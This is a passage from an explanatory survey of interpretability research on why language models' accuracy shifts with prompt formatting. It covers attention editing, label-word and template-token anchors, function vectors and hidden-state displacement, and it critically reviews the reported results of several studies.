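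The benefit also depended on how the model answered. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer, the model trained with tags scored 61.2 percent, slightly below the 61.9 percent of the model trained without them. It did better only when it wrote out its reasoning first, scoring 60.1 percent against 59.0. The large accuracy spreads across delimiters in open models come from evaluations that score answers by probability, where the tags gave no gain. Liu and colleagues list a causal analysis as future work, and the earlier experiment with capital letters shows why one is needed.

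### Editing attention and watching accuracy

A causal test leaves the text alone and changes the weights. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, did this with two models of that time. In a selected set of heads, they multiplied the weight on every token outside a chosen span G by a small factor α and rescaled the result:

$$a'_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\in G\\ \alpha\,a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

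C_i makes the weights sum to one, and α was 0.01. The tasks included answering in JSON, a data format, and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The span was the instruction or the key sentence. LLaMA-7B's average score rose from 67.3 to 95.5, or to 85.9 when the heads were chosen without data from the task under test. Steering all heads on the JSON task gave a lower score than no steering.

Changing attention weights can therefore move accuracy by as much as formatting does. But this edit is much stronger than the effect a delimiter is likely to have, since it would raise the weight of 0.23 in the worked example to 0.97. The experimenters also picked the important span themselves, so the edit added information about the task. When Zhang and colleagues tried to emphasize the span with asterisks or quotation marks instead, the average score fell to 49.4 and 42.2 respectively. The marks helped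 slightly on a task about people's occupations, but with quotation marks the share of valid JSON answers dropped from 60.0 to 4.6 percent.

One of their tests is relevant to the spread in scores between prompts, though it changed the wording of the instruction, not its formatting. Across three versions of the instruction, average scores ranged from 39.3 to 67.1 without steering and from 76.0 to 86.9 with it. The gap shrank from 28 points to 11, but part of the reduction may come from scores moving closer to the maximum.

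In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with an objective computed only from their attention weights, not their answers. Each training prompt held four labeled examples and a question, and the objective rewarded attention to the correct label words and penalized attention to the wrong ones. It applied only to heads that already concentrated on label words, and training changed only the matrices that produce queries and keys. With 512 training prompts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose from 66.6 to 80.2 percent.

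Cho and colleagues then asked the same questions under different prompt templates and recorded the share of templates that gave the most common answer. This share rose from 86.9 to 90.3 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 81.3 to 91.7 percent for GPT2-XL, so disagreement fell by about a quarter for Llama-3-8B and by more than half for GPT2-XL. They measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a model that gets more questions right will tend to give the same answer across templates anyway. Still, the result fits the view that some of the sensitivity to templates comes from heads attending to the wrong labels.

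Few studies have edited a model's attention under an actual change of formatting. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model always answered wrong when the prompt used the field markers "Q:" and "A:", and always answered right when it used a plain question followed by "Answer:". Copying the attention of layer 10 from the correct run into the incorrect run fixed the answer, and copying it in the other direction produced the error. The same edit at layer 9 or 11 failed.

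Sandoval also tested whether formatting tokens crowd out the content. Varying their share of layer 10's attention output between 40 and 60 percent did not change the answer. Their share was higher in the failing format (75.6 percent) than in the working one (59.4 percent), which looks like the dispersion that the attention view predicts. But if the repair worked through attention, it depended on something more specific than the total weight on the template.

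The result needs replication before it can count as strong evidence. Sandoval reports 1,000 runs per format, but at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so these runs essentially repeat one observation. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the edit repaired one of those two. The paper states in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads of the layer, and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The second claim is surprising because nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones. The paper also describes the edit sometimes as copying attention patterns and sometimes as copying the attention layer's output. The output includes the value vectors, so if that is what Sandoval copied, the repair doesn't show that the heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

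Some methods separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which studies why persuasive text changes a model's answers, intervenes on the attention patterns of selected heads in two ways. In replay, the researchers make a change in an earlier layer, record the resulting patterns, and impose them on an untouched run. In freezing, they make the same change but keep the original patterns. The patterns of a few heads accounted for a substantial part of the effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies misleading cues such as a suggested answer, adds log λ to the attention scores of chosen tokens, which multiplies their weights by λ before the softmax normalizes them.

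In the worked example, a λ of about 7.4 raises the target's lead from 1 to 3. Someone could run the dictionary lookup with a poor delimiter, raise the target's score by the same 2 points, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. They could also run it with a good delimiter while freezing the heads' attention patterns to those from the poor one, and measure how much of the good delimiter's advantage disappears. Nobody appears to have run either test for a change of delimiter. Either could show a partial effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patching three heads that read the cue reversed 17 of the 76 answers that a suggestion had flipped.

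## The view that formatting changes what label and template tokens store

In the dictionary lookup, a delimiter could make a head attend to the wrong pair only by changing the hidden states from which the head computes its queries and keys. Other researchers have found that the hidden states of a few kinds of token, mainly label words and template tokens, hold most of the information the model later uses at the last token. A format change could therefore reduce accuracy by altering what these anchor tokens store, even if every head still attends to the right place.

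### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, propose that information moves through a few-shot prompt in two steps. In the early layers, information from the text before each label word collects at that word. In the later layers, this information moves from the label words to the last token, where the model uses it to choose an answer. In the news prompt, the state at "Business" would hold some information about the airline story, so at the final colon it would match the central-bank article better than the state at "Sports" would.

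They tested this on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and on the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion. The prompts held one solved example per class from four classification datasets. To see where information flows, they combined each attention weight with its effect on the answer:

$$I_l=\left|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

A_{h,l} is the matrix of attention weights for head h in layer l, 𝓛 is the loss (how poorly the model predicts the right label), and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The entry for tokens i and j estimates how much the loss would change if token i stopped attending to token j. This estimate is more informative than a raw attention weight, but it is linear and can be wrong for large changes.

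Wang and colleagues averaged this score separately over links from earlier text to label words, links from label words to the last token, and all other links. Links into the label words were strong in the early layers and faded later, while links from the label words to the last token dominated in the later layers.

They then blocked the first step by setting the label words' attention to all earlier tokens to zero. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Doing it in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen non-label words, had little effect. In one news question, the model ranked "World" above the other labels with or without the block. But the block changed its five most likely next tokens from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The two runs would therefore get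 the same score if graded by ranking the labels' probabilities, but different scores if graded by exact prefix matching. The block also cuts the label word off from its field marker, "Answer:", so the experiment can't separate what the label word gets from the article and what it gets from the marker.

The evidence for the second step is correlational. Wang and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how well the last token's attention weights on the label words predict the model's answer. AUC-ROC here is the chance that a label gets more weight on a question where the model outputs it than on one where it doesn't, so 0.5 means no relation. The score was close to 0.8 in the deep layers.

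A compression test gives better evidence that the hidden states, and not just the words, carry the examples' information. Wang and colleagues ran the examples once, kept only the hidden states at the label words and formatting tokens, and placed these in front of each question at every layer. GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8 to 55.6 percent, and GPT2-XL's from 51.9 to 45.0. When given the same tokens as plain text, GPT-J scored 40.8 and GPT2-XL 38.8. States at other words were also useful. The researchers drew 20 random sets of non-label words and kept the set that best preserved the model's original answers. With the states of those words and the formatting tokens, GPT-J reached 52.3 percent.

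When the model had the states of the label words but not those of template tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", accuracy dropped sharply because the model favored common words like "the" over any label. The template tokens seem to store what kind of answer should come next.

Wang and colleagues also describe a way for storage to fail. For a last token q and two label words i and j, the softmax denominators cancel, so the ratio of the two attention weights depends only on the difference between the label words' keys:

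$$\log\frac{A(q,i)}{A(q,j)}=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{k}_i-\mathbf{k}_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the right-hand side is 2 when the model compares "Business" with "Sports" for the central-bank article, "Business" gets 7.4 times as much weight. If a different format makes the two keys more alike and lowers the right-hand side to 0.5, "Business" gets only 1.6 times as much weight, and a small bias toward "Sports" elsewhere in the network could decide the answer. When GPT2-XL sorted questions by type, the pair it confused most was "Description" and "Entity", the two labels with the most similar keys. But the experiments used one template per dataset, so they did not test whether changing the format moves keys closer together.

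### Hiding template tokens from the question

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested all the tokens in the examples, not only the labels. They sorted the tokens into content tokens (most of the words in the articles), stopwords (a short list with commas, periods and words like "the" and "of") and template tokens (field markers, colons and line breaks). The model first processed the whole prompt normally, so every token could gather information. The researchers then hid the states of one kind of token from the test question, always leaving the instruction and the label words visible.

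Each prompt had four solved examples, and the scores are averages over six classification datasets. The table gives accuracy with nothing hidden, and then the change in points:

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stopwords and line breaks hidden | Template and line breaks hidden | Template hidden, line breaks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 58.0 | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 | −5.4 |
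| LLaMA-7B | 74.8 | −2.0 | −9.1 | −37.6 | −12.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.4 | +0.2 | −2.4 | −31.5 | −17.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 81.6 | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 | −9.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.7 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 | −7.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.6 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 | −3.8 |

For LLaMA-2-7B, hiding the content tokens lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and hiding the template tokens lowered it by 32.8, although there are about four times as many content tokens. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference. When the question could attend to only the labels and ten randomly chosen tokens of one kind, Mistral-7B scored 76.3 percent with template tokens, 70.8 with stopwords and 58.0 with content tokens. Since the labels were visible throughout, label words can't be the only anchors in these models.

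Much of the 32.8-point loss depends on hiding line breaks along with the field markers, as the last two columns show. Line breaks belong to both the template and the stopword list, so the main experiment hid them whenever it hid template or stopword tokens. When Bai and colleagues left them visible, the loss for LLaMA-2-7B shrank to 7.7 points. (The caption for these results describes the line breaks as hidden, but the accompanying text and the smaller losses both indicate that they were visible.) Hiding line breaks together with the stopwords lowered this model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so line breaks are not essential on their own. Field markers and line breaks most likely store much of the same information, so the model can do without one as long as it has the other.

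In the main result, LLaMA-2-7B's scores with the template hidden match its scores when it could see only content tokens and labels, to the decimal, on four of the six datasets. These scores should differ, because hiding the template leaves the stopwords visible. If both runs used the same mask on those datasets, part of the 32.8 points comes from hiding stopwords.

Some scores with a hidden template are far below chance. LLaMA-2-7B got 0.9 percent on news topics, where guessing among the four labels would get about 25 percent. A model that had only lost the ability to tell the topics apart would score near 25 percent, so LLaMA-2-7B had probably stopped answering with labels. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw when they left out the formatting tokens.

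The effect remained after instruction tuning. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 76.1 percent with the content hidden and 31.4 percent with the template hidden.

Gemma 3 4B, a newer model from Google, showed a much smaller gap between hiding the content and hiding the template than LLaMA-2-7B did. On three of the datasets, Gemma averaged 85.6 percent with the content hidden and 81.4 with the template hidden, a difference of about 4 points. LLaMA-2-7B scored 77.4 and 24.9 on the same datasets, a difference of more than 52. Bai and colleagues give no score for Gemma with everything visible, so the absolute loss is unknown. Template tokens store something in Gemma, because it scored 85.6 percent when it could see only those and the labels, against 18.0 with only content tokens and labels. But it scored 80.4 with only stopwords and labels, so the stopwords seem to hold nearly everything the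 template does. One model can't show whether this is typical of newer systems. If it is, damage to the template tokens should matter less in them, because the model can get the same information from other tokens.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the template tokens collect information from the articles. They compared hiding the content tokens' states from the question with deleting the content words from the prompt. LLaMA-7B scored 72.8 percent with the states hidden and 54.9 percent with the words deleted. Across the four models compared, scores were 5.5 to 17.9 points higher with the states hidden. The content words therefore help even when their states are hidden from the question, which makes sense if they have already passed information to the template tokens and stopwords.

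### Nonsense, swapped and repeated field markers

To find out what makes a template token useful, Bai and colleagues replaced the field markers. In one version, they swapped the two markers, so that "Answer:" introduced the article and "Article:" introduced the label. In another, they used random strings, which would make the first news example look like this:

```
dsafjkldafdsajk: The airline cut its profit forecast.
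reqwiorewsdafjl: Business
```

The strings either stayed the same in every example or changed from one example to the next. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Normal markers | Swapped markers | Same random strings | Changing random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
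| LLaMA-33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |

The random strings lowered accuracy by 5 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 74.8 to 15.5 percent in LLaMA-7B, and from 81.6 to 68.2 percent in LLaMA-33B. These losses show no clear trend with size, although Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on the meaning of the markers.

Every model did worse when the strings changed from one example to the next, and a follow-up with ordinary words gave the same result. The follow-up marked the article and the label with "dog:" and "cat:" in every example, or with a new pair each time ("juice:" and "wine:", then "sleep:" and "wake:"). On three datasets, LLaMA-2-7B scored 71.5 percent with the repeated pair and 33.5 percent with the changing pairs. It scored 69.8 percent with "article:" and "answer:" throughout, so the irrelevant words worked just as well. When the markers had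 suitable meanings but varied ("input:" and "output:", "text:" and "label:"), the score fell to 38.9 percent. At least for this model, using the same markers in every example mattered much more than using sensible ones.

Consistent markers could help because the state at the third "cat:" can draw on the previous ones, for example through the induction heads described earlier. But an ordinary format change keeps the markers consistent. If an evaluator writes "ANSWER" instead of "Answer", the capitals appear in every example. The repetition result therefore applies to prompts whose examples are formatted differently from one another or from the question, and gives little evidence about the effect of a new format used throughout.

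LLaMA-7B scored 82.4 percent on news topics in the main experiment with the capitalized markers "Article:" and "Answer:", but 36.4 percent in the follow-up with the lower-case markers "article:" and "answer:". This 46-point gap would be large even among the spreads reported for ordinary formats. However, the researchers did not set out to make this comparison, and the two runs may also have differed in the number of solved examples, so casing may not be the cause.

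The last tests used a single solved example, so no marker could repeat across examples. Random strings lowered average accuracy from 64.3 to 10.2 percent for LLaMA-7B and from 71.7 to 54.0 percent for LLaMA-33B (the published average for the larger model's normal prompt, 76.9, does not match its six scores). These figures need some caution because the scores with random strings are identical for film reviews and a logical-inference task in all four models, which suggests a copying error.

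Bai and colleagues then hid the random strings from the question and left only their colons and the label visible. LLaMA-33B's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 44.8 percent. The strings had no meaning, and the model had no earlier example to match them with, so their states probably helped by marking where the text ended and the label began. When the researchers deleted the template from the whole prompt, including the question, accuracy was zero in every model. This is limited evidence about what template tokens store, because a question with no "Answer:" after it gives the model no sign that a label should follow.

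### Punctuation as a store of context

Punctuation and words like "the" also store information, as field markers and line breaks do. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measured how much context the states of different tokens contain and found a surprising amount in these inconspicuous ones. Deleting stopwords, articles and commas consistently lowered scores on MMLU and on BABILong-4k, a test with long inputs, even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant.

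*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests this more directly by setting hidden states to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when the states of nearly all tokens except periods and question marks were set to zero, and it collapsed when only the states of periods and question marks were. Results were weaker and less regular in other models. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers but was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

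Which tokens store information therefore depends on the model. This could be one reason a format that works well for one model often works poorly for another, although neither study tested prompt formats. These experiments mostly covered sentence punctuation, and it's uncertain whether an ampersand between two examples works the same way as a period at the end of a sentence.

### Task vectors at the end of the prompt

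The last token of a few-shot prompt is usually a template token, such as the colon after "Answer", and its state may summarize the whole task. Bai and colleagues describe two studies from 2023, one by Hendel, Geva and Globerson and one by Todd and colleagues, that extracted such states, called task vectors or function vectors, from prompts with solved examples. Adding the extracted vector to the corresponding state in a prompt without examples, or replacing that state with it, gave results comparable to those with all the examples.

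Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted function vectors for 12 simple tasks from six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight templates per task. For a given template and layer ℓ, the vector is a difference of averages:

$$\text{FV}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{without examples}}\right]$$

Each h is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and each average covers 15 prompts. Nadaf then multiplied the vector by a constant, added it to the last token's hidden state in new prompts without examples, and counted the correct answers.

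The result depended heavily on the template. This is the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the antonym task for six of the eight templates, where {X} stands for the given word:

| Template | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| {X} has the opposite meaning of | 0.10 |
| antonym({X}) = | 0.60 |
| What is the antonym of {X}? | 0.76 |
| opposite: {X} → | 0.88 |
| The opposite of {X} is | 0.90 |
| Given the word {X}, the antonym is | 0.92 |

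Other tasks show similar gaps. On plurals, six templates reached 1.00 and "{X} in plural form is" reached 0.16. Using the best layer and multiplier for each template makes these figures somewhat too high, but it can't produce gaps this large.

These templates differ in wording rather than formatting, and they end in different tokens, so each vector comes from a different position in a different sentence. The gap could also come from the question itself, because "Hot has the opposite meaning of" is an odd way to ask for "cold", and a model might handle it badly even with a perfect vector.

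Nadaf also took the vector from one template and added it to prompts written in another. If a template determined what the vector means, this should often fail. On the antonym task, average accuracy was 0.744 across templates and 0.738 within the same template. Over all tasks, transferring vectors between templates of different styles (a sentence and a function call, for example) worked about as well as transferring them between templates of the same style, with no significant difference in any of the six models. The main exception was English-to-Spanish translation, where accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.656.

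The template that the vector came from did matter. Vectors that worked poorly in their own template also worked poorly in others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. These correlations seem to pool all the tasks, so they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. Still, the results suggest that templates mostly lead to the same kind of vector, and that a poor template produces a weak one. If this also holds for formatting, a bad separator would leave the last token with a weak representation of the right task. Using a vector from a good format should then improve accuracy in a bad one, but nobody seems to have tried this with two formats that differ only in spacing or punctuation.

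### How close these tests come to a small formatting change

The largest losses in these experiments come from the largest changes to the prompt. A random string replaces one common word with a series of rare fragments but leaves the colon, the line breaks and the blank line in place. An ordinary formatting change, in the sense of Sclar and colleagues, alters the separators and keeps the words. LLaMA-7B's drop to 15.5 percent therefore shows how much the model relies on familiar field markers, but we can't infer from it what happens when someone removes a space after a colon.

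Masking has a different limitation, which is that it removes a token's state, whereas a new format changes what the state contains. If ": " becomes " - " in the news prompt, the dash may store the same things as the colon did, or something less useful. A researcher could test this by patching only the states of the label words and template tokens from the good format into the bad one, and comparing the recovery with that from patching the content tokens. The studies described here did not try this with two formats that differ by one character.

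The test closest in size to an ordinary formatting edit is one in which Bai and colleagues hid single parts of the template. They let the question attend only to template tokens and labels, and then also hid the colons. Hiding the colons lowered accuracy, averaged over the six datasets, by 1.9 points for OpenLLaMA-3B, 6.9 for LLaMA-7B, 6.4 for LLaMA-13B and 3.1 for LLaMA-33B. These losses are similar in size to the changes that many ordinary formatting edits produce, and much smaller than the 30-point loss from hiding the whole template with its line breaks.

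A colon's state can also lower accuracy. In a version of the test that hid the label words too, LLaMA-33B classified 17.3 percent of film reviews correctly with the colons visible and 88.9 percent with them hidden. Hiding the colons also raised OpenLLaMA-3B's accuracy from 14.3 to 73.2 percent, but it lowered LLaMA-7B's. When the label words were visible, as they are in real prompts, hiding the colons lowered LLaMA-33B's accuracy on the same reviews by only 1.9 points.

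## The view that formatting displaces the whole internal state

Some researchers treat a format change as a disturbance of the entire hidden state, and doubt that any particular attention route or anchor token explains format sensitivity. Two prompts with the same meaning begin as slightly different tokens, every layer processes that difference together with the content, and by the late layers the two states can be far apart. An answer flips if the difference happens to push the model away from the correct label on a question where it was almost undecided.

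The layers after a given point turn the hidden state h into an answer margin m, so we can treat m as a function of h. If a new format moves the state by a displacement Δh, and the displacement is small, then

$$m(\mathbf{h}+\Delta\mathbf{h})\approx m(\mathbf{h})+\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient g lists how fast the margin changes as each number in the state changes. The dot product of g and Δh is the length of g times the length of Δh times the cosine of the angle between them. The answer flips when this product is negative and larger in magnitude than the original margin, so a flip depends on both the direction and the size of the displacement.

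This account fits several regularities described earlier. One extra space can help on one task and hurt on another, because the displacement depends on the rest of the prompt and the gradient depends on the question. A format that works well for one model can work badly for another, because each model has its own gradients. But the account is so flexible that it would fit almost any pattern of scores. It explains the swings only if measured displacements and gradients predict which answers flip.

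### Reading the format from the last layer

Sclar and colleagues tested whether a prompt's format can be identified from the model's hidden state. They ran LLaMA-2-7B on 1,000 questions per task in ten random formats and saved the hidden state from which the model predicts its first answer token. They reduced each state from 4,096 numbers to 100 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and trained a classifier to identify the format. The classifier was at least 98 percent accurate on all 31 tasks, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

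This is partly to be expected. Formats in their grammar often differ in the separator after the last field marker, which is where the prompt ends, so the classifier may only be recognizing a colon or a dash. The last state must also differ when the next token should be `␣Business` in one format and `Business` in another. Neither difference necessarily changes which label the model ranks highest.

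Sclar and colleagues also repeated the classification with only the top two components and compared its success with the spread in accuracy on each task, scored by exact prefix matching. The correlation was 0.42, and 0.56 for prompts with five solved examples, so accuracy tended to vary more on tasks where the formats separated along the largest directions of variation. This correlation is moderate, and because it comes from the last layer, one step before the output, it may largely mean that formats which change the model's output a lot also change its score a lot.

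### A limit on how much a displacement can do

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, turned the idea into an inequality. They look at the log probability of the correct answer y instead of the margin. The first step is the same linear approximation as above, and the second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

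$$|\Delta\log\pi(y)|\;\approx\;|\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{h}|\;\le\;\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

Here π(y) is the probability of y, and g is the gradient of log π(y) at the first prompt's state.

Suppose the model gives "Business" a probability of 0.6 when the news prompt uses colons. The gradient has length 0.05, and replacing the colons with dashes moves the state by 40. The bound is then 0.05 × 40 = 2.0. What happens to the probability depends on the angle between displacement and gradient:

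| Cosine of the angle | Change in log probability | New probability of "Business" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.0 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.22 |
| −0.0125 | −0.025 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The third row shows the typical result for a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of about 0.0125, so the bound would overstate the real change by a factor of about 80.

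Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models, from GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen1.5-4B and Llama3.2-3B, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of their 12 templates differ only in layout, such as whether the options are on separate lines or on one line, but most also differ in wording ("Please answer the following question" or "Could you provide a response to the following question"). In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the displacement between templates grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not fast enough to offset this growth, and the bound rose across the layers in every model and on every benchmark.

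They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class move closer together through the first three of its four stages. They argue that language models don't pull equivalent prompts together in this way, so the two log probabilities need not agree.

The two distances are not quite comparable. The image features were scaled to unit length before their distances were measured, but the figure of 70 must come from unscaled states, because two unit vectors can't be more than 2 apart. Each transformer layer adds to the hidden state, which usually makes it longer, so part of the rise is probably growth in the length of the states. Two states can move many times farther apart this way while the angle between them stays the same.

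A small bound would guarantee that the log probability hardly moves, but a large one still allows any change down to zero, so it doesn't show that a model is sensitive. The inequality also limits the linear approximation, not the true change. In the example, a displacement of 40 pointing exactly along the gradient would, by the linear formula, raise the probability of "Business" from 0.6 to an impossible 4.4. Liu and Chu name the first-order approximation as a limitation and plan to add second-order terms. Finally, the bound concerns only one answer. If dashes lower the log probabilities of "Business" and "Sports" by the same amount, probability ranking gives the same score as before.

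Two other studies found that the distance between internal states is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions differ. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) compared pairs of disturbances to a state that differed in length by at most 10 percent, and found that they could change the model's predictions by very different amounts, depending on their direction. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked words with two meanings through three models of up to 32 billion parameters. The states for the two meanings were farthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged later, while the models' predictions differed most in the last layers. Patching confirmed that the small late differences determined the output. This result concerns distance as a measure rather than formatting, because the two inputs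 should give different predictions when the word means different things.

### Which edits move the state most

Liu and Chu also compared how far different kinds of edits move the internal state. One kind, which is close to formatting, made one to three small changes to the body of the prompt, not its template: duplicating a space, removing the space after a period, flipping the case of one letter or adding a punctuation mark. In most models and datasets, these edits moved the state less than typing errors did and more than replacing the same number of words with synonyms did.

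The proposed explanation is tokenization. A typing error usually breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, while a synonym often replaces one token with another. If that is right, a stray space can change a model's internal state more than a different word does, although a human reader would hardly see the space as the larger change. The result shows how far the state moves, but not how much accuracy falls. The paper is inconsistent about changes in token order. Its main text reports that shifting tokens out of alignment moves the state more than swapping single tokens, but its appendix reports the opposite for all cases.

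Two further results loosely link the displacement to the models' behavior. Within each family, models with a higher average bound also changed their answers more often between templates, but each family has only two or three models, too few to establish a trend. Liu and Chu also split the variation in the next token's logit into a part due to the template and a part due to the question. The template accounted for more in all but two of the GPT-2 models. This is partly because some of their templates end in "Answer:" and others end in the text of the last option, where a letter is much less likely to come next. A shift that raises the logits of all the options equally would also count towards the template's part without changing any answer.

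### Setting the displacement to zero

The causal test is in an appendix. Liu and Chu took two equivalent prompts, replaced the hidden state of the first with that of the second at one layer, and let the model continue. This is activation patching, although they call it steering. They then measured how far the log probability of the correct answer still differed from that of the second prompt. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, with each gap converted into a ratio of probabilities:

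| Layer of the replacement | Remaining gap in log probability | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The gap shrank at every depth in all 11 models and on all four benchmarks, and shrank more at deeper layers. Liu and Chu read this as proof that the displacement causes prompt sensitivity.

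Some of the decline with depth comes from the test itself because, as noted earlier, patching the last token always succeeds at the final layer. The remaining gap is more informative. Patching the states of all tokens would have made the two runs identical from that layer on and closed the gap. Since a gap remained, later layers must still have been reading from tokens whose states differed. Three quarters of the way through the model, those tokens could still double or halve the probability of the right answer. This supports the idea that the difference between two prompts is spread over many positions. It also fits the attention and anchor-token accounts, in which late layers also read from earlier tokens.

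The replacement removes both the length and the direction of the difference, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The results also don't include how many answers became correct.

Some existing prompt sets would separate formatting from wording in such a test. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) defines four layouts of the same question that vary spacing, delimiters, capitals and structure. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses five templates that differ only in letter case, separators and option markers, such as "A." and "A)", and measures how much each change alters the interactions among the question's words. With prompts like these, a researcher could compute the dot product of displacement and gradient for every question and check whether it predicts the flips.

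### Predicting which rewordings break an answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on rewordings in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They didn't change the formatting, so their results show how displacement works in current models but not how much of a formatting effect it explains. They used 500 MMLU questions and six published rewrites of each. One kind of rewrite, for example, put statements into the form "it was X that", and another added a misleading detail. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions. Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568.

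They first tried the linear formula halfway through Qwen's layers. They computed how much each rewrite should reduce the margin and compared that with the model's original margin. This comparison predicted failures less accurately than the original margin alone. The AUC-ROC, here the chance that a rewrite that broke the answer gets a higher risk score than one that didn't, was 0.683 for the formula and 0.869 for the margin. The predicted loss almost never exceeded the margin, even though 8 percent of the rewrites broke the answer.

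A cruder score worked much better. It combined the original margin, the length of the displacement at one layer, and the gain, which is the length at a slightly later layer divided by the length at the first:

| Model | Layers compared | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52 and 54 of 64 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38 and 45 of 60 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

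Hu and colleagues computed these values on questions and kinds of rewrite held out when fitting the score. However, they chose the layers using the same data, which may have inflated the result. In an AI audit of a sample, fewer than half of the rewrites clearly kept the task the same, but the score performed equally well on those that did (0.953).

Comparing rewrites of the same question gives the clearest evidence that displacement helps explain failures beyond the original margin, because they all share that margin. In 92 questions, some rewrites failed and others succeeded. In pairs of a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the larger displacement 68 percent of the time and the larger gain 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

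The fitted score's advantage was less reliable on new questions. The researchers applied the score without changes to rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. For Qwen, it reached 0.926, while the margin alone reached 0.956. A variant that replaced the gain with the later displacement reached 0.978, but the researchers devised it after seeing the first result, and only 15 rewrites had failed.

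### Same length, different answer

Hu and colleagues then showed why length can't be the whole explanation. They split the later displacement into a part along the earlier one and a part at right angles to it:

$$\delta_{54}=(1+q)\,\delta_{52}+\mathbf{r},\qquad \mathbf{r}\perp\delta_{52}$$

By Pythagoras, the length of the later displacement depends only on q and the length of r. Suppose δ₅₂ has length 10, q is 0 and r has length 5. The later displacement then has length 11.2 whichever way r points. But if the margin's gradient has a component of 0.2 along one possible direction of r, an r pointing that way adds 1.0 to the margin and an r pointing the opposite way subtracts 1.0, so a margin of 0.6 becomes either 1.6 or −0.4.

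They tested this in Qwen on 44 questions that had both a failed and a successful rewrite. Keeping all the lengths fixed, they turned r in the failed run to the direction it had in the successful run, which repaired 33 of the 44 answers (75 percent). Turning r by the same angle in random directions repaired about 39 percent, a high rate that suggests many of these answers were already close to changing. In the opposite test, the failed run's direction broke 34 percent of the correct answers, while random directions broke about 1 percent. So two displacements with the same value on the cruder score can lead to different answers.

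Reducing the displacement didn't reliably help either. In Gemma, one set of edits shrank the later displacement more than another set did in 38 of 48 cases, but it didn't correct more answers.

### How local the repair is

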